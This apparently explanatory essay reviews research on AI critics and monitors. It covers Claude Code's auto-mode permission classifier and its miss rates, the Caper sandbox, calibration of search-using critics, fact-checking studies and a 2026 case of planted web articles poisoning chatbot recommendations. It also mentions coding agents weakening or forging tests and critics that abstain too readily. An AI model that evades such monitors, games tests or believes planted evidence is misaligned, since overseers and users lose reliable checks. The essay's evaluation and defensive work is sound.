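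A monitor doesn't need tool results if the user's request and the proposed action are enough to decide whether to allow the action. For example, sending passwords to an unknown address is wrong whatever prompted it. The monitor can also refuse in unclear cases without much disruption. Anthropic reports that a false alarm usually leads to only one retry, because the agent receives the refusal and tries another approach.

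In other cases, the right verdict depends on information that appears only in a tool result. Anthropic gives the example of an agent acting on "job abc123" when the user never named that job. The classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the name by querying the system or made it up, and Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to injection. The same problem arises when the agent issues a command to delete the folder a variable refers to, and the variable's value appeared only in the output of an earlier command. The classifier cannot determine what would be deleted, so under rules Anthropic published later, it blocks the command. The agent can try again with the folder's full name written out, or the user can name it.

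Ambiguous requests are harder still. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 server-maintenance requests that left the target, extent or risk of the work unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because it allows file edits inside the project without consulting the classifier. Those edits made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions the classifier did evaluate, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues chose these requests to be difficult, so the rates do not apply to ordinary work. They also tested the system in its first months, before Anthropic strengthened it.

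A critic cannot decide some cases from the request and the action alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of `make clean && make`, a command programmers run to delete old build files and rebuild a program. A file in the project called the Makefile determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes only the build files, and in another it removes the source code and the project's history. The request and the command are identical in both projects, so a critic that sees nothing else has no basis for allowing one and blocking the other.

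Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command hides destructive code, and paired each with a version that has the same request and command but harmless code. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, and harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, though results with Anthropic's own model may differ. When they replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, and kept the same agent and the same model as judge, harm fell to 6.9%.

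Caper runs each command in a sandbox with no network access before deciding whether to allow it. It records which files the command changed, which sensitive files it read and whether it tried to connect to the internet, then gives the judging model a short report. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. In a separate comparison outside Claude Code, the judging model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins without this report. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of them and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks.

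Wu and colleagues also varied how much of the conversation the judging model could read. The table shows the results with and without the report. The full conversation includes shortened tool outputs.

| What the model read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and report | 1.0% | 0% |
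| Full conversation and report | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, reading the conversation made the model more cautious but no better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. With the report, the model did slightly better without the conversation. This partly supports Anthropic's preference for a short record, but the hidden harm in these tasks was always a deleted or overwritten file, which a model can recognise without knowing much about the request. Caper's report can also contain text written by an attacker, because it includes excerpts from changed files. Wu and colleagues list this as a possible attack but did not test an attacker who adapts to the system.

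Anthropic has since given its classifier some outside evidence too. It hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack auto mode, and responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Claude Code now also checks for unsaved work before running a command that could destroy it, and passes the result to the classifier. The miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier still cannot read web pages or command output. Anthropic's software decides which facts to look up and reports them in a fixed form, which leaves an attacker little room to add instructions.

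A critic that checks factual claims cannot rely on such a short list of facts. For example, the name of the singer of the *Half & Half* theme song appears in neither the question nor the wrong answer. A critic working from memory could abstain whenever it is unsure, but a fact-checker that abstains on every unfamiliar claim is of little use. When a monitor blocks an unfamiliar action, by contrast, the agent often only has to try again. A fact-checker can still adopt half of Anthropic's design by ignoring the arguments of the party it is judging and searching for its own evidence.

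The other half is harder to apply to factual claims. In auto mode, the user's permission comes from the user's messages and most hostile text comes from tool results, so Anthropic can remove the tool results and keep the messages. For a factual claim, the same web search can return both the page that settles the question and a page that an attacker has planted.

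## The case that the kind of tool decides

A code interpreter avoids that problem because its output doesn't come from web pages. Xuan and colleagues argue that it also has an advantage when nobody is trying to deceive the model. A faulty program often stops with an error message, which signals to the model that something went wrong. A web search nearly always returns results, even if they are irrelevant, inaccurate or too thin to answer the question. With no sign of failure, the model proceeds as if the search had confirmed its answer. Retrieved pages also tend to repeat the words of the query, and the model can mistake that overlap for support.

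The difference is one of degree, since a program can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing, as Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. But if they are right, search could make a critic more accurate and its remaining errors harder to spot, because the critic would state them more confidently and people might rely on it too much.

### The pilot study

Xuan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters, in three set-ups: from memory, with a prompt that let it use a tool, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. They tested search on two sets of factual questions and code on three sets of mathematics problems, two of them from AIME, a difficult American school competition.

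They measured how sure the model was when it was wrong, using the mean confidence on incorrect predictions (MCIP):

MCIP = (1 / |W|) × Σ pᵢ

W is the set of questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups, |W| is the size of that set, and pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer to question i. If it answered three such questions with confidence 0.80, 0.95 and 0.95, the MCIP would be 0.90. Using the same questions for every set-up keeps the comparison fair, because a more accurate set-up would otherwise be left with only the harder ones. Each cell of the table gives accuracy, then MCIP.

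| Tool | Test | From memory | Tool, prompted | Tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Natural Questions | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
| Search | HotpotQA | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
| Code | AIME 2024 | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
| Code | AIME 2025 | 15.7%, 0.968 | 5.8%, 0.904 | 19.8%, 0.879 |
| Code | MATH-500 | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

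Search and trained code use both made the model more accurate, but search made it more confident in its mistakes, while trained code use made it less confident in them. The changes in confidence between answering from memory and trained tool use were statistically significant.

MCIP does not measure how often the model is wrong. Subtracting accuracy from MCIP gives a rough estimate of overall overconfidence, if the model is about as confident in its correct answers. With trained search, this estimate fell from 72 points to 52 on Natural Questions, because accuracy rose much more than confidence. On HotpotQA it hardly changed, from 67 to 69. The model therefore became surer of its mistakes without clearly becoming more overconfident overall.

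By the same estimate, prompted code use was worse than memory. On MATH-500, confidence in wrong answers fell by about 6 points, but accuracy fell by 15. The model had probably not learned to use the tool. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family similarly took a long, mistaken route through an AIME problem after receiving a Python tool. Small critics in the TIR-Judge experiments also gained almost nothing from code until they had trained with it. Code's advantage in the pilot study therefore depends on training as well as the kind of tool.

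### Rewarding accurate confidence

Xuan and colleagues then tried to correct the overconfidence by changing the reward in training. The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and its reward is

R = 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²) if the answer is right

R = −β₂ × q² if the answer is wrong

The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence matters. If both are 1, a right answer with confidence 0.9 earns 1 + (1 − 0.01) = 1.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence loses 0.81. With confidence 0.2, the wrong answer would lose only 0.04.

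With equal weights, a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model states confidence q, its average reward is p × (2 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q², which is highest when q equals p. With unequal weights, the best q would be above or below p.

The reward also separates right answers from wrong ones, giving at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. Under RLCR, an earlier reward by Damani and colleagues, right and wrong answers both earn 0 if the model reports no confidence in them, so a model can avoid losses by giving wrong answers and reporting no confidence. When Xuan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model with RLCR, its accuracy on Natural Questions was 22.3%, about half that of the ordinary search-trained model.

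They compared the results using calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, with larger groups counting for more. The new reward cut the 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error on Natural Questions from 0.528 to 0.303 and slightly raised its accuracy. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions the model had not trained on, the error fell from 0.610 to 0.192. Two other small models also improved.

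The reward also reduced calibration error when the model used code, from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 and from 0.692 to 0.573 on the harder AIME 2024. After this training, the error was still much higher when the model used code on AIME problems than when it searched for facts, but the gap between the two math benchmarks shows that the difficulty of the task can matter more than the kind of tool.

A later comparison was less favourable to Xuan and colleagues' new reward. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search and tested it on eight question sets. Training for accuracy alone gave a calibration error of 0.518 and an accuracy of 37.0%. The new reward cut the error to 0.300 but lowered accuracy to 33.5%, and it made calibration worse on two of the eight sets. RLCR reached an error of 0.188 with an accuracy of 36.7%. On another model, Qwen3-4B, RLCR lost accuracy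 and the new reward did not, so the better choice seems to depend on the model.

Xu, Liang and colleagues also found that some of the overconfidence appears after the search ends. Before calibration training, the 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error was 0.557 when it gave its confidence right after the last search, and 0.633 when it did so after writing its answer.

### Larger models

The pilot study used one very small model, but much larger models also become less well calibrated with search. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) gave four commercial models 783 factual questions that they could in principle answer from memory. Web search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7%, but its calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 86.8%, and its calibration error rose from 0.08 to 0.21.

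Kale's explanation, overconfidence, cannot fully account for this if the figures cover all the questions. A model that is right 90.7% of the time can be overconfident by at most 9.3 points on average, even if it always claims to be certain, so GPT-5's error of 17 points would have to include many answers in which it was underconfident. The results do show that confidence became a worse guide to accuracy.

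A model's stated confidence can be useful even when it is poorly calibrated. In *BrowseConf* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.1 got only 53% of hard research questions right when it stated a confidence of 90% to 94%. But its accuracy was close to zero when its stated confidence was below 70%, so a developer could still use low confidence to decide which answers to discard.

Search quality also matters. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) compared two search programs on the same fixed collection of documents. With the better program, accuracy rose for the OpenAI models GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and o3. Calibration error fell from 13.5% to 9.1% for GPT-5 and from 69% to 55% for GPT-4.1, but rose from 12.6% to 16.8% for o3. GPT-4.1 had a far higher error than the other two models with either program, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice of search program.

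Xuan and colleagues blame irrelevant and misleading text in the search results, but experiments that add such text only partly support them. In *NOVA* (2026), models became more confident when they received unhelpful passages alongside the correct one. When the extra passages contradicted the correct one, the models stayed about as confident as before. But *URAG* (2026) added ten random documents to each set of search results and found that most systems became less accurate and less certain on two of three tests. One of those tests, DialFact, consists of claims from conversations to be fact-checked.

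### When search improves stated probabilities

Forecasting is a useful test because the model's answer is a probability. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Each model forecast each question at five points in its life, with and without web search, for 15,000 forecasts in all. The search returned only pages from before the forecast date, and the models did not see the betting prices.

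Lee and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.09, and lower is better. They then compared each model with the betting market:

Brier skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A skill score of 0 means the model did as well as the market price, and a negative score means it did worse. Across all questions and dates, search raised every model's skill score by 0.14 to 0.59. Evidence tools therefore do not always distort confidence badly enough to outweigh the information they provide.

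Search still made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date, and its effect varied greatly by subject. It helped all ten models on economics and sports but hurt seven on politics and six on science and technology. On politics, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search (a skill score of −0.005), but its score fell to −0.484 with search, meaning its Brier score was about 48% higher than the market's. Each subject had only 30 questions, and Lee and colleagues did not calculate margins of error, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

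Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report a much larger benefit. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), removed the confidence labels that scientists had attached, and asked models to restore them. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label for 48.7% of statements from memory and 89.3% with search. But the IPCC publishes each label right after its statement, and Lacombe and colleagues do not mention blocking those reports from the search, so the model may have found the answers there. They also measured how well the model judged the scientists' confidence rather than its own.

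### From answering questions to criticism

Most of these experiments test models that answer questions or make forecasts. A critic starts with somebody else's answer, which may make it more sceptical or lead it to look for evidence that supports the answer. Two studies test tasks closer to criticism.

Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, had models judge each option in 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions as true or false. GPT-5.5 was right about 88.9% of the options from memory and 95.6% when it received a written line of reasoning based on a medical database. This evidence tool also made the model's confidence better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, contrary to the pattern in the pilot study. The evidence was unusually good, though, because the dataset's creators had built each line of reasoning from an expert's explanation of the answer.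 A web search would rarely find anything so well suited to the question.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied code reviewers on 100 programming tasks. The reviewers could read the repository and its history but could not run code. Each estimated the chance that a change written by another copy of the same model was correct.

| Reviewer | Changes that were correct | Average estimate | Overconfidence | Overconfidence when told to find bugs |
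|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 39 points | 26 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 55 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 34 points | 20 points |

These results fit the idea that reading without running anything leaves a critic too confident. But *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that LLM judges are overconfident in general. The reviewers were also very overconfident when they saw only the task and the original repository, and seeing the finished change reduced Gemini's overconfidence from 77 points to 55. Kaddour and colleagues did not test reviewers that could run the code, so the experiment does not show how much a verification tool would have helped.

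Code can also give false reassurance. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems for which a program was useful but could not supply the whole solution. Access to code raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. But when the final answers were correct, the solutions written with code left out slightly more necessary steps, and GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the reasoning written without code in 52.4% of comparisons. For o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 preferred the solutions written with code.

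The models sometimes checked many cases by computer and treated the result as a proof. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did not measure confidence, so this does not directly contradict the pilot study, but it does show that a model can treat a successful program run as confirmation, much as Xuan and colleagues say it treats a search. A code reviewer would make the same mistake if it concluded from three passing tests that the program had no faults.

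### Who can change what the tool returns

The distinction between evidence tools and verification tools concerns how a model can go wrong when no one interferes. To assess the risk of manipulation, a developer also needs to know who can change what the tool returns. That may be nobody, an outsider such as someone who writes a web page, or the party being judged.

| Tool | Kind of tool | Who can change what it returns |
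|---|---|---|
| Web search | Evidence | Outsiders, including the judged party if it can publish pages |
| Curated archive | Evidence | Nobody, once its curators have closed it |
| Code repository | Evidence | The judged party and other contributors |
| Test suite | Verification | The judged party if it can edit the tests or the program that runs them, otherwise nobody |
| Proof checker | Verification | Nobody, if the judged party controls neither the checker nor the statement to be proved |

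A curated archive, which is an evidence tool, can therefore be safer from tampering than a test suite. Pavlíček and colleagues used such archives, with about twenty million Wikipedia passages for some claims and a stored collection of web pages for each of the others. Nobody could add a page in response to a claim, but any falsehood already in the collection would remain. An archive also covers less than the web. The 3-billion-parameter model that Xuan and colleagues trained to search answered 35% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and 76% using live web search.

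When a critic consults a repository, it is often reading text written by the party it is judging. This can mislead the critic even if nobody intends it to. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, a reviewer that had not seen the proposed change gave it a 45% chance of success because the programmer would need to know an exact setting name. A reviewer that saw the finished code found its logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the change failed. A dishonest author could make such code look even more convincing by adding comments and documentation.

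A test suite gives the same result for the same program, but that helps little if the coding agent being judged can weaken the tests or forge their results. Developers can reduce this risk by preventing the agent from changing the tests or the program that runs them. An agent that can read the tests can still write code that passes them without solving the general problem.

A proof checker applies fixed rules to every step of a formal proof, so the author's persuasiveness has no effect and no case goes unchecked. But somebody still has to translate the original claim into formal language. If the party being judged does this, it can add an assumption that makes the statement easy to prove, and the checker will correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement. Most claims about people and events cannot be translated this way.

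Some tools combine both kinds of output. Caper's sandbox report, for example, contains a computed list of changed files alongside excerpts that an attacker may have written.

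## Whether missing evidence is what makes critics wrong

A tool that other people can tamper with may still be worth using if it prevents enough errors, which depends on why critics make them. A search should correct many verdicts if critics lack evidence, but if they misread evidence they already have, more searching adds cost and exposure to manipulation for little gain. Both problems occur. Search greatly improved the small critics that Badshah and colleagues tested, but some still gave the wrong verdict when the search results contained the answer.

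### When the evidence is easy to find

Pavlíček and colleagues designed their study to separate the two causes. They checked 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC. FEVER 2.0 contains claims written to make fact-checking systems fail, and AVeriTeC contains real-world claims with evidence from the web. Human annotators had recorded the evidence they used, so the researchers could follow it through each step and see whether it reached the critic. Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters gave all the verdicts in the main experiment.

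The critic first searched small stores built from the annotators' evidence, so that the evidence would be almost impossible to miss. The stores held 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and between one and ten of the annotators' own questions and answers for each AVeriTeC claim. Annotators had recorded evidence for 228 of the 293 claims. For 226 of those, a single search put all of the recorded evidence into the evidence packet.

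The final verdict was still wrong on 78 claims. Evidence was recorded for 62 of them, and the critic had the complete evidence for 56 of those 62.

The system's most common mistake was abstaining. It answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and the packet was complete for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of those 33. On the other 18, it gave a definite verdict, but the validation program replaced it with an abstention.

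The Labor Day claim, where the model entered a verdict that contradicted its own reasoning, is one of those 18. More searching would not have helped. The model made the same mistake on four other claims, and each time its marks on the passages pointed to the right answer.

The rule about reported speech did more harm. It triggered an extra check on 15 claims, which withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct. On AVeriTeC, the validation rules together reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. A system that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66, because two thirds of those claims are false, but it would have got every other kind of claim wrong.

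When the model itself abstained, it often seemed to apply a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did. One claim was that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, and the evidence described it as science fiction. The annotators counted that as a refutation, but the model did not, which is defensible because a film can be both. In four other cases, the evidence showed that a claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site, and the model abstained on the grounds that the passages did not address the event itself. Pavlíček and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to sort the abstentions by cause, without independent human checks, so these explanations are tentative. The split between 15 and 18, however, comes directly from the saved replies.

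Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical packets to ten models, including the one from the main experiment, and all ten abstained on some of the 215 claims with a definite label. Larger models did not always abstain less. The 9-billion-parameter model abstained on 17 claims, the fewest of the ten, while a 122-billion-parameter model from the same family abstained on 28. The highest count was 82. Eight of the ten also made the Labor Day mistake at least once, giving a verdict that contradicted all of their own confident passage marks. The researchers did not check whether these packets were complete, so some abstentions may have been justified.

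AI critics that check scientific peer reviews make similar errors. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks reviewers' statements against the paper under review. The researchers inspected 150 cases in which the critic wrongly failed to accept a claim taken from the paper itself. In 55% of them, the critic had the right passage but did not accept the claim because the passage did not repeat some detail, such as an exact count. The search missed the passage in 36%, and the critic's reply was in an unusable format in the remaining 9%. On harder claims from real reviews, giving the critic the whole paper did not raise accuracy.

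### When the critic has to search a large collection

Pavlíček and colleagues then checked the same 293 claims against full collections, which held about 20.8 million passages for the Wikipedia claims and a total of 72,768 archived web documents for the AVeriTeC claims. The table compares a single search in both settings with an agent that chose its own searches in the full collections.

| | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
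|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, small stores, one search | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy, full collections, one search | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy, full collections, search agent | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |
| Complete evidence in packet, small stores, one search | 65 of 66 | 62 of 62 | 99 of 100 |
| Complete evidence in packet, full collections, one search | 54 of 66 | 55 of 62 | 6 of 99 |

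With one search, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. The two AVeriTeC figures for complete evidence measure different things, because the small stores held the annotators' answers and the full collections held the web pages the annotators had cited. For each error on a claim that had evidence, the next table shows what happened to that evidence.

| What happened to the evidence | Small stores | Full collections |
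|---|---|---|
| It was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not return it | 0 | 28 |
| The system left part of it out of the packet | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| The packet was complete but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| All errors | 62 | 90 |

In the full collections, most errors therefore occurred when evidence was missing. The missing evidence did not necessarily cause each error, since another page might have settled the claim. The critic was still right on 23 of the 60 AVeriTeC claims for which the collection lacked at least one cited page. On the 39 claims for which the collection had every cited page, correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13, but the search rarely returned all those pages.

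The results differed for the Wikipedia claims, where the critic did worse with more text to read. On claims with recorded evidence, it made 27 errors whether it used the small stores or all of Wikipedia. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from the 65 claims that annotators had marked "not enough information". The critic was right on 49 of these with the small stores and on 14 with all of Wikipedia. For 39 of the 65, the small store contained nothing on the subject, which made abstaining easy. Wikipedia had pages on those subjects, and the critic gave a definite verdict in 48 of its 51 errors. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages justified any of these verdicts, but the pattern fits the argument by Xuan and colleagues that a model can mistake related text for confirmation.

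More elaborate searching did not recover the lost accuracy. One method asked the model after each search whether the packet was sufficient and what was missing. Another planned up to three questions in advance and followed up on any left unanswered. For 19 Wikipedia claims, the collection contained complete evidence but a single search did not find all of it. These methods completed the evidence for at most three more claims in each set. In a rerun that reduced random variation, asking whether the packet was sufficient gained one to four points but used more than twice as many model calls.

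The search agent needed eight to eleven model calls per claim, versus about one for a single search. Its packets were also complete for fewer claims. Its gains on FEVER and AVeriTeC and its loss on FEVER 2.0 were all small enough to be due to chance. On 714 Wikipedia claims that the researchers had not used before, the agent scored 54.2% and a single search scored 55.7%.

Supporters of tools can use these results to argue that a critic needs good evidence, because the same model scored 65% on real-world claims when it had the annotators' answers and 36% when it had to search archived pages. Sceptics can point out that when evidence was easy to find, nearly all the errors arose after the search, and when it was hard to find, extra searching barely helped. These observations are compatible, because a better collection, or a better way of ranking its contents, could help a great deal even if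 searching the same collection again does not.

The study did not test a critic working from memory, so it cannot show how much searching helps. The researchers had also used the 293 claims while developing the system, and only one small model controlled the searches. The collections were closed, so nobody could plant false evidence in them.

### When someone has already checked the claim

Research on political claims seems to support more strongly the view that critics lack evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims already rated by the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The main comparison used 6,137 claims and PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models with macro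 F1, which gives each rating equal weight and has a maximum of 1.

Standard models working from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Models trained to reason at length scored only about 0.06 higher on average, and one did worse than its standard version. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it, but they almost never cited a page, so they may have made little use of it.

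The researchers also built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the summaries closest to the claim. The right summary was among the top three 96% of the time. Providing these summaries improved scores by 233% on average, and GPT-4o scored 0.90 when given nine. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by their ability to reason about it.

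But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that found the right summary could copy the answer without weighing any evidence. Web search offered a similar shortcut, since GPT-4o with search linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. These results show that a critic can do well on a claim that a trusted organisation has already checked, which is useful because false claims often circulate repeatedly. They are much weaker evidence of how a critic would do on a new claim. A test of how well the models weigh evidence would have to leave the verdict out of the summaries. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may search and reason better.

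In Pavlíček and colleagues' small AVeriTeC stores, the annotators' answers also sometimes stated the fact-checker's conclusion, yet accuracy was only 65%. The difference in accuracy may come from how plainly the text states the verdict, though the studies also used different models and labels.

### When the extra text is poor

Open web search did not help GPT-4o check legal claims. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) gave the model 500 claims, written in everyday language, about US Supreme Court rulings. It had to decide whether each claim was supported, refuted or based on a ruling that the court had since overruled, and name the relevant cases. It was right on 60.0% of the claims from memory and 57.4% with search.

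That gap is only 13 claims and could be chance. The score for naming the right cases also fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.212 out of 1. Putta and colleagues blame irrelevant search results, but part of the drop comes from their scoring, because the model had to choose from a list of 3,299 cases and the search sometimes returned cases not on it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that open search failed to help than that it did harm. A search program trained on the legal claims raised the share of relevant cases that appeared in the top five results from 54% to 79%. Putta and colleagues tested that program separately from the critic, so its effect on verdicts is unknown.

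Extra context can also distract a code reviewer. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 350 proposed code changes. When the models saw only the changed lines, they found between 15% and 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. All eight did better with a short prompt containing the changes and a summary than with a somewhat longer one that added details such as how the code runs and what its tests expect. Kumar suggests that the additional text drew attention away from the change itself.

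A reviewer can be given plenty of text and still lack the evidence it needs. An error analysis in *AACR-Bench* (2026) describes reviewers that received code snippets chosen by an automatic search. These were often unrelated to the fault, so the reviewers caught only what was visible in the changed lines, such as spelling mistakes. *AACR-Bench* favours reviewers that look up what they need as they work. OpenAI's code reviewer does this, and it found more serious problems once it could explore the whole repository.

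### When the evidence conflicts

When a claim has good evidence on both sides, the right verdict may be that the evidence conflicts. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested whether critics would give that verdict on 150 claims that the AVeriTeC dataset labels as conflicting. The critics were given the annotators' evidence, which covered both sides, so a search could not have fixed their mistakes.

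One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models read both parts and answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

The panel gave a firm verdict on 28 of the 150 claims, or 18.7%. Four newer models, tested separately, did so more often.

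| Model | Firm verdicts on claims labelled as conflicting |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% |

The instructions had strongly steered the models towards the right label by describing when to choose "conflicting", telling them not to reduce a mixed case to one side and giving three worked examples. With neutral instructions that only named and briefly explained the four labels, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

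Two of the models could often detect the conflict when asked about it directly. Xu showed them the same evidence in a new conversation and asked only whether it contained important support and important refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both in 29 of the 44 cases where it had given a firm verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. In each of these cases the model could quote a passage from each side. The test was too unreliable on the other two models to support a conclusion.

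Making a model list the evidence for and against a claim before its verdict made three of the four models less likely to give firm verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence. For GPT-5.6 Terra, though, much of the improvement came from using the "conflicting" label more freely. It gave 17 fewer firm verdicts on conflicting claims but wrongly marked 11 more one-sided claims as conflicting. Filtering verdicts by confidence did not work well either. The panel's average confidence was 90% in its firm verdicts on conflicting claims and 93% in its correct firm verdicts on one-sided claims, so a threshold that removed most of the mistakes would also have removed many correct answers.

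These rates depend on the dataset's labels, which are open to dispute. Many readers would call "refuted" a reasonable answer to the mask claim. Two reviewers independently labelled 20 of the claims and agreed on ten, none of which was a case of conflict, so people have not confirmed any of the rates Xu reports.

Xu's critics gave verdicts too readily, while those in Pavlíček and colleagues' small stores abstained too readily. Instructions, labels and validation rules differed between the studies, so how readily a critic decides seems to depend partly on how its developers set it up. In both cases the critics had the evidence but had trouble deciding what it established.

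### When the evidence comes from a proof checker

A verification tool may not improve a critic much, even when the tool's evidence is almost always right. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a critic that judges whether a mathematical statement in ordinary language means the same as its translation into Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker.

ProofPatch uses Lean to look for signs of a bad translation. It searches for counterexamples, removes assumptions one at a time to see whether they were needed, and tests whether the assumptions contradict each other. For example, a theorem about a number that is both less than 3 and greater than 5 is worthless, because no such number exists and any conclusion would follow.

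Che and colleagues ran these checks on 1,527 statements whose translations had been labeled faithful or unfaithful. When the researchers counted only counterexamples and contradictions, the checks flagged 47 statements, 45 of them correctly according to the labels. When they also counted unnecessary assumptions, the checks flagged 85 statements, 75 of them correctly, but still caught only about 8% of the unfaithful translations.

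The critic, a 122-billion-parameter model, was right 84.5% of the time on its own. Adding the results of the checks to its prompt left accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.0%. The researchers then counted any statement with a counterexample or contradiction as unfaithful, whatever the critic said. This veto changed seven verdicts and corrected five of them, for an accuracy of 84.7%. The other two changes counted as errors because the translations were labeled faithful, but both formal statements are false when the number in them is zero, so the veto may have been right about those as well.

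Pavlíček and colleagues' validation rules also overruled the critic, with worse results. Across their ten models, the rules removed 57 correct verdicts and corrected 22 wrong ones. The rules mostly tested whether a model had filled in its reply consistently, which is weak evidence of whether the claim is true, whereas a counterexample shows that a statement is false. A check therefore needs to be accurate to overrule a critic safely, but it doesn't need to apply often.

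The veto gained so little because the critic had already rejected 40 of the 47 flagged statements. Most of the other bad translations were true and free of contradictions but made a different claim from the original, for instance because a phrase such as "for every" was misplaced. To catch those, the critic has to understand what the author meant, and the proof checker provides no information about that.

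## Whether outsiders can plant evidence that critics believe

Nobody was trying to mislead the critics in those experiments, but somebody might on the open web, where false pages are easy to publish.

On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV featured a nonexistent smart wristband called Apollo-9 in its annual consumer-rights programme. Its invented features included quantum-entanglement sensors and "black hole-level battery life". *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that journalists made up the product and uploaded more than a dozen promotional articles to a marketing platform. Within hours, two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband to people who asked about wearable devices. Caixin Global (2026) instead reports that an industry insider invented the product and that the models took days to pick it up, but in both accounts a dozen or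 so articles were enough.

The platform sold generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing web content so that AI systems will find and repeat it. Much of this is ordinary marketing, but some sellers flood the web with invented reviews and experts. A three-month subscription in China cost between about $520 and $4,765, according to China Media Project (2026), and one provider said it had served more than 200 clients in a year. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) found that some users still received the recommendation a day after the broadcast, although most chatbots later corrected it. By June, sellers were still offering much the same service under names such as "source management", according to Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026).

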